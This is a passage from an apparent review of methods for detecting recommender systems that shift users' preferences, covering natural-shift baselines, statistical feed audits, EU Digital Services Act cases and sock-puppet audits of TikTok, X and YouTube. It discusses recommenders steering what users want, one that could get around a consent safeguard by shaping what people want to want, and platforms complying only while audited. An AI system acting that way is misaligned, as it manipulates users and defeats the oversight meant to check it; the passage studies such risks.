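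If people were like this, polarisation would be part of the shared effect and the distance would not measure it, while a recommender that prevented it would look unnatural. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, apply the same rule to individual users and design such a recommender. They first show that it is easy to make someone like an item under this rule. If η is 0.1, showing an item 24 times raises a person's affinity for it from 0.1 to about 0.7, on a scale that ends at 1. They then give an algorithm that mixes content to keep preferences roughly where they began, provided that the catalogue is varied enough. Their system is nearly perfect when judged against initial preferences, but would be suspect when judged against natural shifts. The two safe paths can therefore conflict, and the penalty, which adds them together, only compromises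 between them.

Carroll and colleagues accept that any recommender influences preferences, but argue that random slates at least remove the system's agency, since nothing selects items for their effect on the user. This is a good reason to use a random baseline to look for steering, but a weaker reason to call preference changes under random slates natural. The argument also depends on the catalogue, which in their case was spread evenly. On a platform where most items are sensational, random slates would be mostly sensational too, and any taste for sensation people acquired from them would count as natural.

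### Whether an unforced change is a good one

Even if a random recommender did reproduce how people change when left alone, those changes can be bad, and the objection from meta-preferences still applies. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* raises this objection against this method in particular, and finds the idea of penalising the wrong kind of shift promising but its execution lacking. One of its two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A recipe site that gradually introduced mushroom dishes would help that author, but the method would penalise the site because random recipes would not have had the same effect.

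The same paper proposes that a recommender able to predict how an item will change someone should ask for consent first, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. This would use the forecasts of Carroll and colleagues without their standard of naturalness. The paper acknowledges that the system could get around this safeguard by influencing what people want to want and then obtaining their consent.

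Carroll and colleagues write that their list of safe shifts is unlikely to be complete, and they do not claim that natural shifts are the only good ones. For the sake of caution, they accept that the method will penalise some harmless systems, and they treat a large distance as a reason to look more closely. This is a fair answer to the complaint about mushrooms, which concerns false alarms, but it is less help with harmful changes that random content would also cause.

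### The choice model and the circular score

The distance also depends on the assumed choice model. In the earlier example, a woman picks political videos 69% of the time from an evenly divided slate. With β = 4, her estimated preferences are (0.6, 0.8), a mild leaning towards politics. If an analyst wrongly assumed β = 1, the same choices would imply roughly (0.18, 0.98), an almost exclusive interest in politics. And if her β rose over the months because she got better at finding what she likes, an analyst who assumed a constant β would mistake the change in her choices for a change in her preferences.

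Carroll and colleagues reply that without an assumption like this, inferring hidden preferences from choices is probably too hard. Some algorithms learn the choice model and the rules of preference change together, but they need simplifying assumptions that real people are unlikely to satisfy. Earlier simulations assumed that the whole process of preference change was known, so assuming only the choice model is progress. Carroll and colleagues also tested a moderately wrong β and found that the network's estimates stayed close to those of the exact calculation. Larger errors in β made the estimates worse, but they also made the network worse at predicting choices, which a platform could observe. This safeguard is only partial, because different preferences can sometimes produce exactly the same choices.

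The paper also ranks the penalised recommenders by the same sum of three terms that they were trained to maximise. Their high scores show that the training worked, but they are not independent evidence that users are better off. Comparing the two unpenalised systems avoids this circularity, because neither was trained on the sum. Their scores are consistent with the plots, in which the long-horizon system shifts people's preferences furthest. But the researchers used their own judgement about points on a circle to decide whether that shift was undesirable, and they write that they chose the set-up so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to shift preferences.

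The experiments did not test any deployed recommender or model users' moods. CITRIS, a University of California research institute with which two of the paper's authors are affiliated, nevertheless presented the study as showing that some recommender systems try to manipulate what users want, believe and feel.

### Earlier or later preferences

Whichever baseline a study uses, someone has to decide whether to judge the result by the person's preferences before the change or after it. Carroll and colleagues address this question in their 2024 paper on AI alignment with changing reward functions. They set aside the problem of measurement by assuming that a designer knows every state of mind a person could be in and what the person would want in each.

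In the paper's main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob initially values this at −100, but once he has seen them he becomes a believer and values each further showing at +100. If the system leaves him alone, he keeps his original views, or returns to them if they have changed. The paper compares eight possible objectives for the system, five of which are enough to show the difficulty.

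| Whose preferences judge each step | What the system does to the sceptical Bob | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob's at that moment | Converts him, if there are at least three steps (−100 + 100 + 100) | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Bob's at the end | Converts him, even if there is only one step | Ignores the earlier person completely |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone | Would keep a Bob who started as a believer in that state, even if he later changed his mind |
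| Those Bob would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Gives up on improving people beyond how they would have developed anyway |
| Those of every Bob there could be | Leaves him alone | Often permits nothing except inaction |

Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement come closest to the first row, because each click shows what the user wants at that moment. Natural preference shifts are based on the idea in the fourth row. The 2024 paper lists the group's own 2022 method there, along with the proposal by Farquhar and colleagues.

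This objective also fails when people would dislike the life their natural preferences favour. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but does nothing about it, and would hate being one. Left alone, he keeps the ambition, so his natural preferences favour the poet's life. A system that serves those preferences will urge him to become a poet and then to remain one, even though it makes him miserable. By the 2022 formula, the distance from his natural preferences would be negative, because his life as a poet satisfies those preferences better than the ones he now has. The penalised long-horizon recommender showed a mild version of this pattern when it served users' initial preferences better than their current ones.

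The last row of the table is the 2024 paper's own proposal. It allows a system to influence someone only if the result would be at least as good as having no system, judged by every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the systems that pass, the designer picks one that no other passing system improves on by some of those preferences without being worse by others. This rule prevents harm as judged by any of those preferences, but in Bob's case only inaction passes. That seems too strict for a tutor or a therapist, whose purpose is to change people.

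The paper also makes a point that applies to every distance measure. If Bob's numbers stayed the same but he instead hated exercise and would come to love it once the system got him started, most people would want the system to act. No formula that uses only preferences and how they change can distinguish this case from the original. The 2024 paper suggests that letting people's preferences cover the changes themselves might help, which concedes a good part of the objection from meta-preferences. Carroll later wrote *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* with Tan Zhi-Xuan and the two critics who had raised that objection, Ashton and Franklin.

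### Real user data

No published work appears to have applied the 2022 method to real users. The 2024 paper still lists more realistic settings with real human data as future work. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) places the method among the few that learn from data how preferences change, rather than taking a model from earlier literature.

The most similar studies that use real data have a different purpose. *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) aims to keep recommendations accurate as users' tastes change. It fits a model to logs that include people's interactions with books. When the mix of categories a user interacts with changes, the model's internal representation of that user changes by a similar amount. This check compares the model with what people consumed and has no baseline, so it cannot show whether the recommender changed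 their tastes.

Applying the full method to a real platform would be harder than the simulation suggests. In half of the simulated histories, the recommender showed the same even spread of content as the random recommender 80% of the time, so the network had plenty of evidence about how people respond to random slates. Carroll and colleagues hope that real logs would come from many different recommenders, but if all of those were personalised, the estimated natural shift would be an extrapolation to conditions that no user had experienced. A platform could fill the gap by giving a small group of users random slates for a few months, then checking the network's forecasts against what that group later chose. But this would already be a randomised trial, so the platform could compare the groups without the network.

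## Statistical tests that compare a feed with a baseline feed

A randomised trial takes months and needs the platform's cooperation, so a regulator may be unable to run one. Feeds are easier to obtain, and several researchers have therefore tried to turn a rule such as "a feed should not sway its users too much" into a statistical test that uses only the feeds.

### From a rule to a hypothesis

Cen and Shah (2021), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, start with rules that require the algorithm to behave similarly for two inputs that differ in a specified way. An input is everything the platform uses to build a feed, including a person's profile, contacts and history. For example, a ban on targeting advertisements by sexual orientation becomes a requirement that two users who are identical except for their orientation get similar advertisements. The auditor can invent these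 users, so the test doesn't need real people's data. The auditor needs to know what feed the algorithm produces for each input, but not how the algorithm works.

Two feeds can have no posts in common and still give the same impression of a subject, so Cen and Shah define similarity by the effect on decisions. They consider two hypothetical, identical people who each see one of the feeds and then face the same choices, such as where to eat or whether to get vaccinated. The algorithm is "decision-robust" if, whatever the choices, nobody could confidently tell from the two people's decisions that its inputs differed.

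The auditor can't observe these decisions, because the people are imaginary. Cen and Shah get around this by treating a feed as m items that the platform draws independently from a probability distribution with parameters θ. One parameter might be the share of posts that favour vaccination. In this model the input affects decisions only through the items, so if the items don't reveal a difference in θ, decisions based on them can't reveal it either. The auditor tests two hypotheses:

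H₀: θ = θ′ (the platform complies)

H₁: θ ≠ θ′ (the platform does not comply)

The auditor also chooses a false-alarm rate ε, which is the highest acceptable probability of failing a platform that complies. The platform fails if

(θ̂ − θ̂′)ᵀ I(θ̂) (θ̂ − θ̂′) ≥ (2/m) χ²_r(1 − ε)

Here θ̂ and θ̂′ are the estimates from the two feeds, and r is the number of parameters. I(θ̂) is the Fisher information, which measures how much a single item reveals about θ. The last term comes from the chi-squared distribution and grows as the auditor tolerates fewer false alarms. The false-alarm guarantee is exact only in the limit of very long feeds.

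### An example with vaccine posts

Suppose every post is either for or against vaccination. The only parameter is then the share p of favourable posts, and the Fisher information is 1/(p(1 − p)). With ε at 5%, the chi-squared value is 3.84, so the threshold for feeds of 100 posts is 2/100 × 3.84, or 0.077. If one feed has 60% favourable posts and the other has 50%, the left-hand side is 0.1² / (0.6 × 0.4), or 0.042. This is below the threshold, so the platform passes. The table gives three more invented cases.

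| Favourable posts in the two feeds | Posts per feed | Left-hand side | Threshold | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% and 50% | 100 | 0.042 | 0.077 | Pass |
| 60% and 40% | 100 | 0.167 | 0.077 | Fail |
| 60% and 40% | 30 | 0.167 | 0.256 | Pass |
| 95% and 85% | 100 | 0.211 | 0.077 | Fail |

The gap between 60% and 40% fails the test with 100 posts per feed but passes with 30. A pass therefore means that the auditor lacks evidence of a difference, not that the feeds are alike. If the algorithm's true shares were 60% and 40%, an audit of 30 posts per feed would detect the difference only about a third of the time, and an audit of 100 posts about four times in five. Limiting the false-alarm rate protects the platform from being failed wrongly, but users are protected only if the feeds are long enough for the test to detect a real difference.

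The last row has the same ten-point gap as the first but fails the test because its feeds are nearly one-sided, which makes p easier to estimate. Cen and Shah welcome this side effect because it gives a platform that wants more room to personalise a reason to show people both sides.

They also interpret the estimate θ̂ as the belief of a "most gullible user", who takes the feed at face value and absorbs all the information in it. A firm supporter of vaccination who ignores the feed would react less, as would someone who only skims the headlines. They argue that if the most gullible user's decisions don't reveal a difference between the feed and the baseline, no other user's decisions will.

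This argument limits how detectable an effect is but doesn't limit its size. In the third row, a gullible reader of one feed would conclude that 60% of opinion favours vaccination, and a gullible reader of the other would conclude that 40% does. They could easily make different decisions, even though the auditor couldn't rule out that the two feeds differed by chance.

### Comparing a feed with what the user signed up for

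Both feeds in this test come from the personalised system, so an algorithm that pushed everyone towards the same view would pass. The 2023 framework by Cen and colleagues instead compares each user's feed with a baseline feed for the same user.

The framework divides the available content into two pools. The baseline pool holds what the user has agreed to see, such as friends' updates and posts from followed accounts. The injected pool holds what the platform may add, such as advertisements and suggested posts. By default, the baseline feed is a random draw from the baseline pool, though an auditor could use a chronological list instead. The platform has to let the auditor run both the baseline algorithm and the real one.

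For each test user, the auditor obtains both feeds and shuffles them, so their labels can't affect the result. The auditor then estimates the parameters of each feed and applies the earlier threshold twice, using the Fisher information from each feed in turn. If any test user's feeds exceed the threshold, the platform fails.

Testing many users makes a false alarm more likely, so each test must require a larger difference before it flags a feed. With 100 users and an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, each test is allowed a rate of 0.05%. In the vaccine example, this raises the threshold for 100 posts from 0.077 to about 0.24, and the test no longer flags the gap between 60% and 40%. An audit of many users can therefore miss a tilt in one person's feed that a test of that person alone would have caught.

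The framework is appealing partly for legal reasons. In the United States, free-speech protections and Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for what their users post, make it hard for officials to decide what a feed may contain. Under the framework, the standard comes from each user's own choices instead.

Cen and colleagues tried the audit in a simulation in which every post gives an estimate of the local temperature. The baseline posts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, each feed has 30 posts, and the false-alarm rate is 1%. Feeds further from the baseline failed more often, but narrow feeds failed more readily than varied ones. This follows from the formula. If a feed has a mean of 0.5 and sampling error is ignored, the larger of the two test values is 1.0 when the feed's variance is 0.5, well above the threshold of 0.61, but only 0.375 when the variance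 is 1.5, so the more varied feed passes.

The average slant is the same in both cases. A platform that profits from that slant can keep it and add variety until the feed passes, which may be better for users than a narrow feed but doesn't remove the slant. Cen and colleagues state conditions under which passing costs the platform nothing. But their proof adds variety to both feeds, and in this framework the platform isn't allowed to change the baseline. With the baseline fixed, the second check limits how far the average can move, so their result looks too optimistic.

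### Tests that follow a feed over time

A small tilt can pass a test every day but fail when the days are tested together. Suppose a platform shows 30 vaccine posts a day, of which 60% are favourable, compared with 50% in the baseline. The daily test value is 0.042, below the threshold of 0.256, so the platform passes. Over 30 days there are 900 posts and the threshold falls to 0.009, so the same tilt clearly fails.

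Huleihel and Refael (2024), in *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing*, object that an auditor would have to repeat the earlier tests endlessly, and that an uncooperative platform could comply only while someone was testing it. They also drop the assumption that a feed's items are independent, and instead model the feed as a Markov chain, in which the probability of each item depends on the one before it.

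Comparing how often one subject follows another can reveal differences that don't appear in each subject's overall share of posts. Imagine two feeds that are both half politics and half sport. In the baseline feed, which Huleihel and Refael call the reference feed, the next post is political half the time, whatever came before. In the platform's feed, a political post follows another political post 90% of the time and follows a sports post only 10% of the time. The platform's feed therefore has long runs of one subject, even though both feeds have the same share of each.

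Their measure of the difference is

V = average over users of max_i Σ_j |P(i, j) − Q(i, j)|

where P(i, j) is the probability that an item of type j follows one of type i in the reference feed, and Q(i, j) is the same probability in the platform's feed. In the example, the chance that politics follows politics differs by 0.4, and so does the chance that sport does, so V is 0.8 for this user. The highest possible value is 2.

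The auditor sets two tolerances, ε₁ and a larger ε₂. With high probability, the test passes a platform whose V is at most ε₁ and fails one whose V is at least ε₂. It has no guarantee for values in between. This is more realistic than a null hypothesis of exact equality, under which a platform with even a trivial difference fails once the auditor has enough data.

The other change is to average over users instead of testing for the most gullible one. Huleihel and Refael argue that the most gullible user may be more gullible than any real person, which would cause too many false alarms, and that a test built around this user would block the slow, natural changes of opinion that everyone else might undergo. But an average can hide a large effect on a few people. If one user in ten got the feed with long runs and the other nine got feeds identical to their reference feeds, V would be 0.08, and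 an auditor with ε₁ at 0.1 would pass the platform. The worst case seems the better choice when the worry is that feeds draw a susceptible minority into extreme material, and Huleihel and Refael note that their method can handle it too.

The auditor needs both feeds for every user throughout the period, which must be long enough for every type of item to appear many times. Huleihel and Refael acknowledge that this may be hard to arrange.

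### What the auditor changes and what the auditor measures

*A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) sorts existing metrics by their intervention, which helps to show what these tests leave out. A causal audit metric needs an intervention, an outcome, and a formula that turns the outcome into a number.

| What the auditor changes | Usual outcome | Example |
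| --- | --- | --- |
| The recommendations | The user's ratings | Whether people rate films differently after a change of algorithm |
| Other users' data | The user's ratings | Whether people copy the ratings they see others give |
| The user's own ratings | The user's recommendations | Whether someone can steer the feed towards a new subject |

They also distinguish three kinds of metric. Associational metrics, such as the diversity of current recommendations, describe the system as it runs, without intervention. Interventional metrics estimate what would happen after a change. Counterfactual metrics estimate what would have happened if the past had been different. If someone's feed is full of cat videos, a counterfactual metric could estimate whether it would be more varied had that person rated the earlier cat videos badly. If it would, the narrow feed doesn't show that the person lacked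 control over it.

Sharma and colleagues use the scheme to define two new metrics. Reachability is how much a user can raise the chance of getting a particular item by changing their own ratings, and stability is how little a user's recommendations change when someone else changes their ratings. They computed both for systems trained on film ratings from 6,040 people. Matrix factorisation had higher reachability but lower stability than a recurrent neural network, which processes each user's history in sequence.

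To detect a preference shift, an auditor has to change the recommendations and then measure what the person chooses from a fixed set of options. Feed-comparison tests change the algorithm or its input, but they measure only the feed and rely on a theory to connect feeds to people's decisions. If that theory is right, a pass puts a statistical bound on how differently the two feeds could influence someone, but the test doesn't measure whether anyone's preferences changed.

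A platform can therefore fail the test without having changed anyone. Its feed may differ greatly from the baseline while users scroll past the extra material, just as real people mostly don't follow recommendations to extreme videos as automated audits do. Users may also change on a platform that passes, either because the baseline feed would change them just as much (the shared effect again) or because the two feeds differ in something the parameters leave out. For example, an audit that counts posts for and against vaccination will not detect that the posts have become angrier.

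Huleihel and Refael's audit needs no access to beliefs, which they count as an advantage because it protects privacy. That is a fair reason to use such tests for routine supervision, but these papers contain no evidence that the tests track real changes in people. Cen and Shah ran no experiments, and the temperature simulation had no users who could change their minds.

### Article 38 and feeds without profiling

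Platforms have little commercial reason to supply the baseline feed these audits need, but European Union law requires something close to it. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires very large online platforms and search engines to provide "at least one option for each of their recommender systems" that does not rely on profiling. Services count as very large if they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Profiling is the automated analysis of personal data, such as a person's online behaviour, to evaluate or predict things about them.

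Two other articles govern how users reach this option. Article 27(3) requires that users be able to choose and change their preferred option at any time, directly and easily, in the part of the service where the recommendations appear. Article 25 bans designs that manipulate users or impair their ability to choose freely.

Article 38 requires an option without profiling but doesn't say what that feed should contain, and platforms have designed theirs differently. According to *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026), which the digital-rights network EDRi filed with the Belgian regulator, some introduced a chronological feed of followed accounts in 2023. LinkedIn has a switch at the top of the feed between "Most relevant first" and "Most recent first". On YouTube, people have to turn off their watch history, which takes at least five steps on the website and seven in the Android app,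 and no step mentions a feed without profiling. The landing page then shows only a prompt to turn the history back on. Recommendations still appear beside a playing video, and EDRi presumes that these don't use profiling. EDRi wants YouTube to fill the landing page with popular videos instead.

In 2025 the German civil-rights organisation GFF (2025) complained that Meta made its non-algorithmic feed hard to choose and impossible to set as a default. The Dutch group Bits of Freedom sued over similar problems, and on 2 October 2025 the District Court of Amsterdam found that Meta had broken the law. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) recounts that Facebook and Instagram returned people to the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app or moved between sections. The court ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choices and make the option easy to find. It refused to require on-screen labels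 such as "Profiled", according to CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose*.

Meta changed its Dutch interface in January 2026. In March an appeal court upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, and by May Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. When Fabbri wrote in July, the European Commission had not issued an official interpretation of Article 27(3). EU authorities have also acted against profiled feeds themselves. *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the EU told TikTok in November 2026 to change its For You feed.

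The Article 38 options are useful to an auditor who only wants to compare feeds. The auditor can collect both versions from the same account without special access, and researchers often use automated accounts for this. But the option provides a different baseline on each platform. A gap between LinkedIn's two feeds reflects ranking by relevance instead of recency, while YouTube's landing page has no second feed to compare. Auditors therefore can't use the results to rank platforms by how strongly they personalise.

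The non-personalised options are less suitable as control conditions for measuring changes in people, because switching them on often changes more than the recommendations. Instagram users who chose the alternative feed lost direct access to their messages, according to EDRi's *Judge in the Bits of Freedom vs. Meta lawsuit*, and YouTube users lose their watch history and some personalised features in other Google products. If these users' preferences later differ from other people's, any of these changes could be the cause.

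The automatic return to the profiled feed also mixes the two conditions. Suppose personalisation adds 8 points to users' taste for political video, but people in the baseline group spend half their time back in the profiled feed. If the effect is proportional to exposure, the measured difference will be only 4 points. Since January 2026 Dutch users have been able to stay in the alternative feed, so the Netherlands is a better place than most for such a trial.

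Researchers would still have to assign people to the feeds at random, since people who go through seven steps to avoid profiling are unlikely to be typical users. It is also unclear how many people choose these options. In August 2025 the Commission invited bids for research on topics including how often users switch to a recommender without profiling.

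## Audits with automated accounts

Real people's accounts differ in many ways at once, so researchers comparing feeds often use sock puppets, which are accounts they run themselves, usually with software, to imitate users and record how the platform responds. Many early audits used sock puppets to follow chains of YouTube recommendations and see whether they led to extreme videos. Newer audits control for chance more carefully, and some compare a personalised feed directly with a chronological one.

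### From a new account to a recorded feed

The accounts should have no history that the platform could link to them. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), Kaplan, Patel and colleagues ran TikTok's Android app on simulated phones. Before creating accounts, they cleared the app's data and reset the phones' advertising identifiers, and they skipped TikTok's question about interests. Platforms also suspend accounts that behave like programs. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues ran 1,120 accounts on X. To avoid detection, they created the accounts gradually, connected each through an internet address in its supposed location, and paused between actions as a person would.

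Each puppet then needs a persona, a set of interests or opinions that the platform can infer from its behaviour. Yan and Wu (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, wanted some puppets to look left-wing and others right-wing. In a pilot, the puppets watched many partisan videos, but their feeds didn't become noticeably partisan. Yan and Wu then had each puppet search for five prominent channels, such as MSNBC or Fox News, and watch ten videos from each, on three days.

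Yan and Wu checked whether TikTok had detected the personas by looking at about 60 videos that it recommended to each puppet. A puppet passed if more than 35% of its videos were political and more of them matched its political leaning than the opposite one. Seventeen of the 20 puppets passed, four of them only after extra training. For the left-wing puppets that passed, 45% of the videos were left-leaning and 5% were right-leaning. Excluding the three puppets that failed makes sense for studying how TikTok treats users whose politics it has detected, but the results then don't cover other users.

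The check can alter the feed, because TikTok counts a video that plays as watched. Yan and Wu therefore requested each list of recommendations and ended the session before anything played.

After their audit in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) used European data-protection law to obtain TikTok's records about their bots. They found that in some scenarios the recommender may not have used the bots' likes and follows. On TikTok's website, following didn't seem to work for ordinary accounts either. An auditor who didn't check these records could easily conclude that following someone has little effect on the feed.

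The program usually records by saving whatever appears on the page. On TikTok's phone app, Kaplan and colleagues intercepted the network traffic instead. They could have tapped "Share" on each video to get its link, but TikTok might have counted that as a sign of interest.

### Separating personalisation from noise

Two accounts with identical histories still get different feeds because the algorithm has a random element, people upload new videos between visits, and content varies by place. Platforms also test new versions of their algorithms on only some accounts. Auditors measure this noise by running matched control accounts at the same time.

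Mosnar and colleagues ran their bots in pairs. In the basic scenario, both bots behaved identically and watched 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart. In the other scenarios, one bot differed in a single respect, such as its location, how long it watched or what it liked. In a hypothetical example, identical bots share 70% of their videos, and the overlap falls to 55% when one of them likes certain videos. Of the 45% of videos that then differ, liking explains about 15 percentage points and noise explains the other 30.

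Researchers can't rule out a platform test with a single pair of bots. If TikTok has put one of the bots on an experimental version of the algorithm, its feed may differ in every session, and this will look like an effect of liking. Mosnar and colleagues repeated some scenarios with fresh pairs and found no significant differences. Using several accounts in every condition is more thorough, because chance differences then tend to average out.

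Yan and Wu used groups of this kind to study the order in which TikTok shows comments. For each video, they ranked all pairs of accounts by how much their comment lists differed, and calculated

R = (mean rank of pairs from different groups − mean rank of pairs from the same group) / (N(N − 1)/4)

where N is the number of accounts. R is 1 if every left-right pair differs more than every pair from the same side, and around 0 if political leaning makes no difference. They then shuffled the lists at random 1,000 times to see how large R would get by chance.

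Audits also need to control for time and place. In *Empire Amplifier*, Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026) studied which languages YouTube recommends in Kyrgyzstan. They used each automated account only once, so that nothing carried over between trials, and ran 232 trials in the capital, Bishkek, at the same time as 232 in Kochkor, a village where people rarely speak Russian. The recommendations were similar in both places, so local language use doesn't seem to affect them.

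These controls make comparisons within an audit more reliable, but an audit still measures one platform at one time, and its results are fairly weak evidence about the same platform a few years later. Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months trying to reproduce earlier TikTok audits. One of these, by Boeker and Urman, had found that following an account personalised the feed most. In the new audit, more than three and a half years later, watching videos had the strongest effect. The algorithm may have changed, but the available videos had also changed, and the problem with registering follows may have contributed. Mosnar and colleagues also found that using a different metric, or slightly different topics of interest, could lead to quite different conclusions.

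### X's ranked feed and its chronological feed

X has long offered both a ranked feed and a chronological one, so auditors can record the personalised feed and a baseline feed from the same account. In *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025) did this around the American midterm elections of November 2022. Each of their automated accounts began by following one Senate candidate. Twice a day it followed up to six more accounts, taken from either its network's retweets or Twitter's suggestions. It never liked or posted anything. After dropping two automated accounts with incomplete data, the researchers analysed the remaining 18.

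The ranked feed leaned slightly further right than the chronological one, whether a puppet followed mostly left-leaning accounts, mostly right-leaning ones or a mixture. But the accounts a puppet followed affected its feed's political slant more than whether the feed was ranked or chronological. Because the puppets never engaged with posts, Duskin and colleagues describe their results as the recommender's "algorithmic priors", its behaviour before it has any clicks to learn from. Such an audit can detect a general slant but not how the feed changes as a user responds to it.

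Morosini and colleagues had AI agents respond to posts as 14 personas, which the researchers wrote using census data and the Pew Research Center's classification of American voters. For every post, the language model GPT-4o was given the persona and chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Each account had eight sessions a day of about ten minutes each, half on the ranked For You feed and half on the chronological Following feed. The audit ran for 24 days from election day in November 2024 and recorded over 200,000 post views. Two of the researchers, Cen and Mądry, had earlier proposed the framework for comparing feeds with a baseline feed.

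The researchers define amplification as

(share of the For You feed / share of the Following feed − 1) × 100%

The For You shares in this table follow from the other two overall figures.

| Type of post | Following feed | For You feed | Amplification, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political | 38.0% | 43.4% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
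| Right-leaning | 14.9% | 18.4% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | 6.1% | −6.1% | −1.4% | −17.0% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | 18.5% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | 5.4% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% |

The percentages can mislead when the starting share is small. Toxic posts have the largest overall amplification, but their share rises by only 1.5 percentage points, compared with 5.4 for political posts. The overall fall in left-leaning posts and the small fall in toxic posts for right-leaning accounts could both be due to chance.

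X boosted right-leaning posts about equally whichever way the account leaned. Morosini and colleagues conclude that this boost is a general feature of the ranking, rather than a result of showing people what they agree with. An audit that only compared left-leaning with right-leaning accounts would have missed the boost. But X reduced left-leaning posts only for right-leaning accounts, which looks like personalisation.

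The researchers also tested whether X responded to demographic details. They split the 80 accounts for each persona into four groups of 20. One group kept the persona's original profile, and the others appeared to have a different age, gender or location. The AI agent's instructions stayed the same, so any difference between groups beyond chance had to come from X's response to the profile. On average, the changes had little effect. For individual personas, 26 of 252 estimates were statistically significant, when chance would produce about 13, and the effects went in different directions. Morosini and colleagues treat these results as exploratory, but they show how an average can hide personalisation that affects groups differently.

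None of these comparisons isolates the effect of ranking, because the For You feed also contains posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. These can make up most of the feed. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) used two almost identical automated accounts that followed the same 64 politicians from eight parties, and saved the first 35 posts of each feed every half hour for four weeks. Only 20% of the posts in the For You feed came from followed accounts. Morosini and colleagues accept that their figures measure the whole effect of switching feeds.

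X also influences the chronological feed. The AI agents chose whom to follow from a page of X's suggestions, and half of Duskin's puppets grew their networks in a similar way. Morosini's agents could also follow people they saw in the For You feed, whose posts would then appear in the Following feed. This would make the two feeds more alike, so the true differences may be larger than those in the table.

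The reason for the rightward skew is less clear than the skew itself. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) analysed real Twitter users' feeds from February 2023, using both versions of each user's feed captured at the same moment. Right-leaning accounts again gained visibility in the ranked feed, but the gain disappeared once the researchers accounted for how agitating the accounts' posts were, whether the accounts were verified, and whether Twitter's owner, Elon Musk, had replied to or shared them. The algorithm may therefore promote a style of posting and closeness to Musk rather than a political position, though users get the same extra exposure to right-leaning accounts either way.

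### TikTok's feed controls and comment order

TikTok infers interests largely from what people watch, so a person who wants less of something has to get the algorithm to detect this. Kaplan and colleagues cloned accounts to test how well this works. TikTok's app constantly reports what an account has watched to the company. The researchers recorded these reports, altered them to look as if they came from a new account, and sent them again. This gave the new account the same viewing history without playing any videos. In a test, the feeds of four clones contained about as many cooking videos as the original account's feed, and far more than the feeds of three accounts with no history.

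Cloning gives the auditor several copies of the same "user" at once, which is impossible with people. Kaplan and colleagues first trained accounts on cooking, fitness or sports betting by having them search for the topic and watch 25 videos. Over the next 200 videos in the feed, the accounts watched anything on the topic and skipped the rest. By the end, cooking made up 44.5% of the cooking account's feed, compared with 8.5% for an untrained account. For sports betting, the figures were 44.5% and 1.5%.

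The researchers then gave clones of the cooking account different instructions for another 200 videos.

| What the clones did with cooking videos | Share of cooking videos in the feed |
| --- | --- |
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then marked them "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from that of accounts with no history. In 15 further runs across the three topics, "Not Interested" was more effective than skipping in ten and about as effective in the other five. The button works, at least for an automated account that uses it every time, but TikTok puts it in the "Share" menu or behind a long press, where many people may never find it.

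In a final phase, some clones went back to watching videos on the topic while others kept rejecting them. Kaplan and colleagues call it a relapse if the returning clone then got significantly more of these videos. This happened in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in 5 of 15 after "Not Interested".

The puppets in the experiment returned to the topic because their instructions changed. The experiment therefore does not test whether TikTok draws people back into interests they are trying to give up, as the word "relapse" suggests. A person who had grown to like cooking again would want the feed to respond this way. It is also unclear how much the old history contributed. No account took up the topic for the first time in the final phase for comparison, so TikTok could have been learning the interest from scratch.

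Yan and Wu's audit of comment sections found personalisation that counting items would not detect. In April 2025, 17 trained puppets and five untrained ones opened 65 videos about the 2024 American election with comments from both sides. TikTok offers no chronological order for comments, so the untrained accounts had to serve as the baseline.

All the accounts saw nearly the same top ten comments. On most videos, the comments also appeared in a similar order, but R exceeded 0.25 for over a quarter of the videos, meaning the order differed noticeably more between groups than within them. The differences between left-wing and right-wing puppets tended to be larger where one side dominated the discussion.

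A one-sided discussion has few opposing comments to move, so it is hard to tell whether TikTok moves agreeable comments up. Only five strongly personalised videos had enough comments from both sides to check, all from the broadcaster C-SPAN. On some of them, right-wing puppets saw right-leaning comments nearer the top than left-wing puppets did. Left-leaning comments showed no consistent pattern.

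### Replaying real viewing histories

Real users mostly don't follow recommendations to extreme videos, so Horta Ribeiro and colleagues argue that audits are of limited use for measuring radicalisation unless they model how people choose. Two of them, Horta Ribeiro and West, later helped develop a design that includes real people's choices, described in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024). Bots first replayed a real person's viewing history, and then some of them switched to following a fixed rule.

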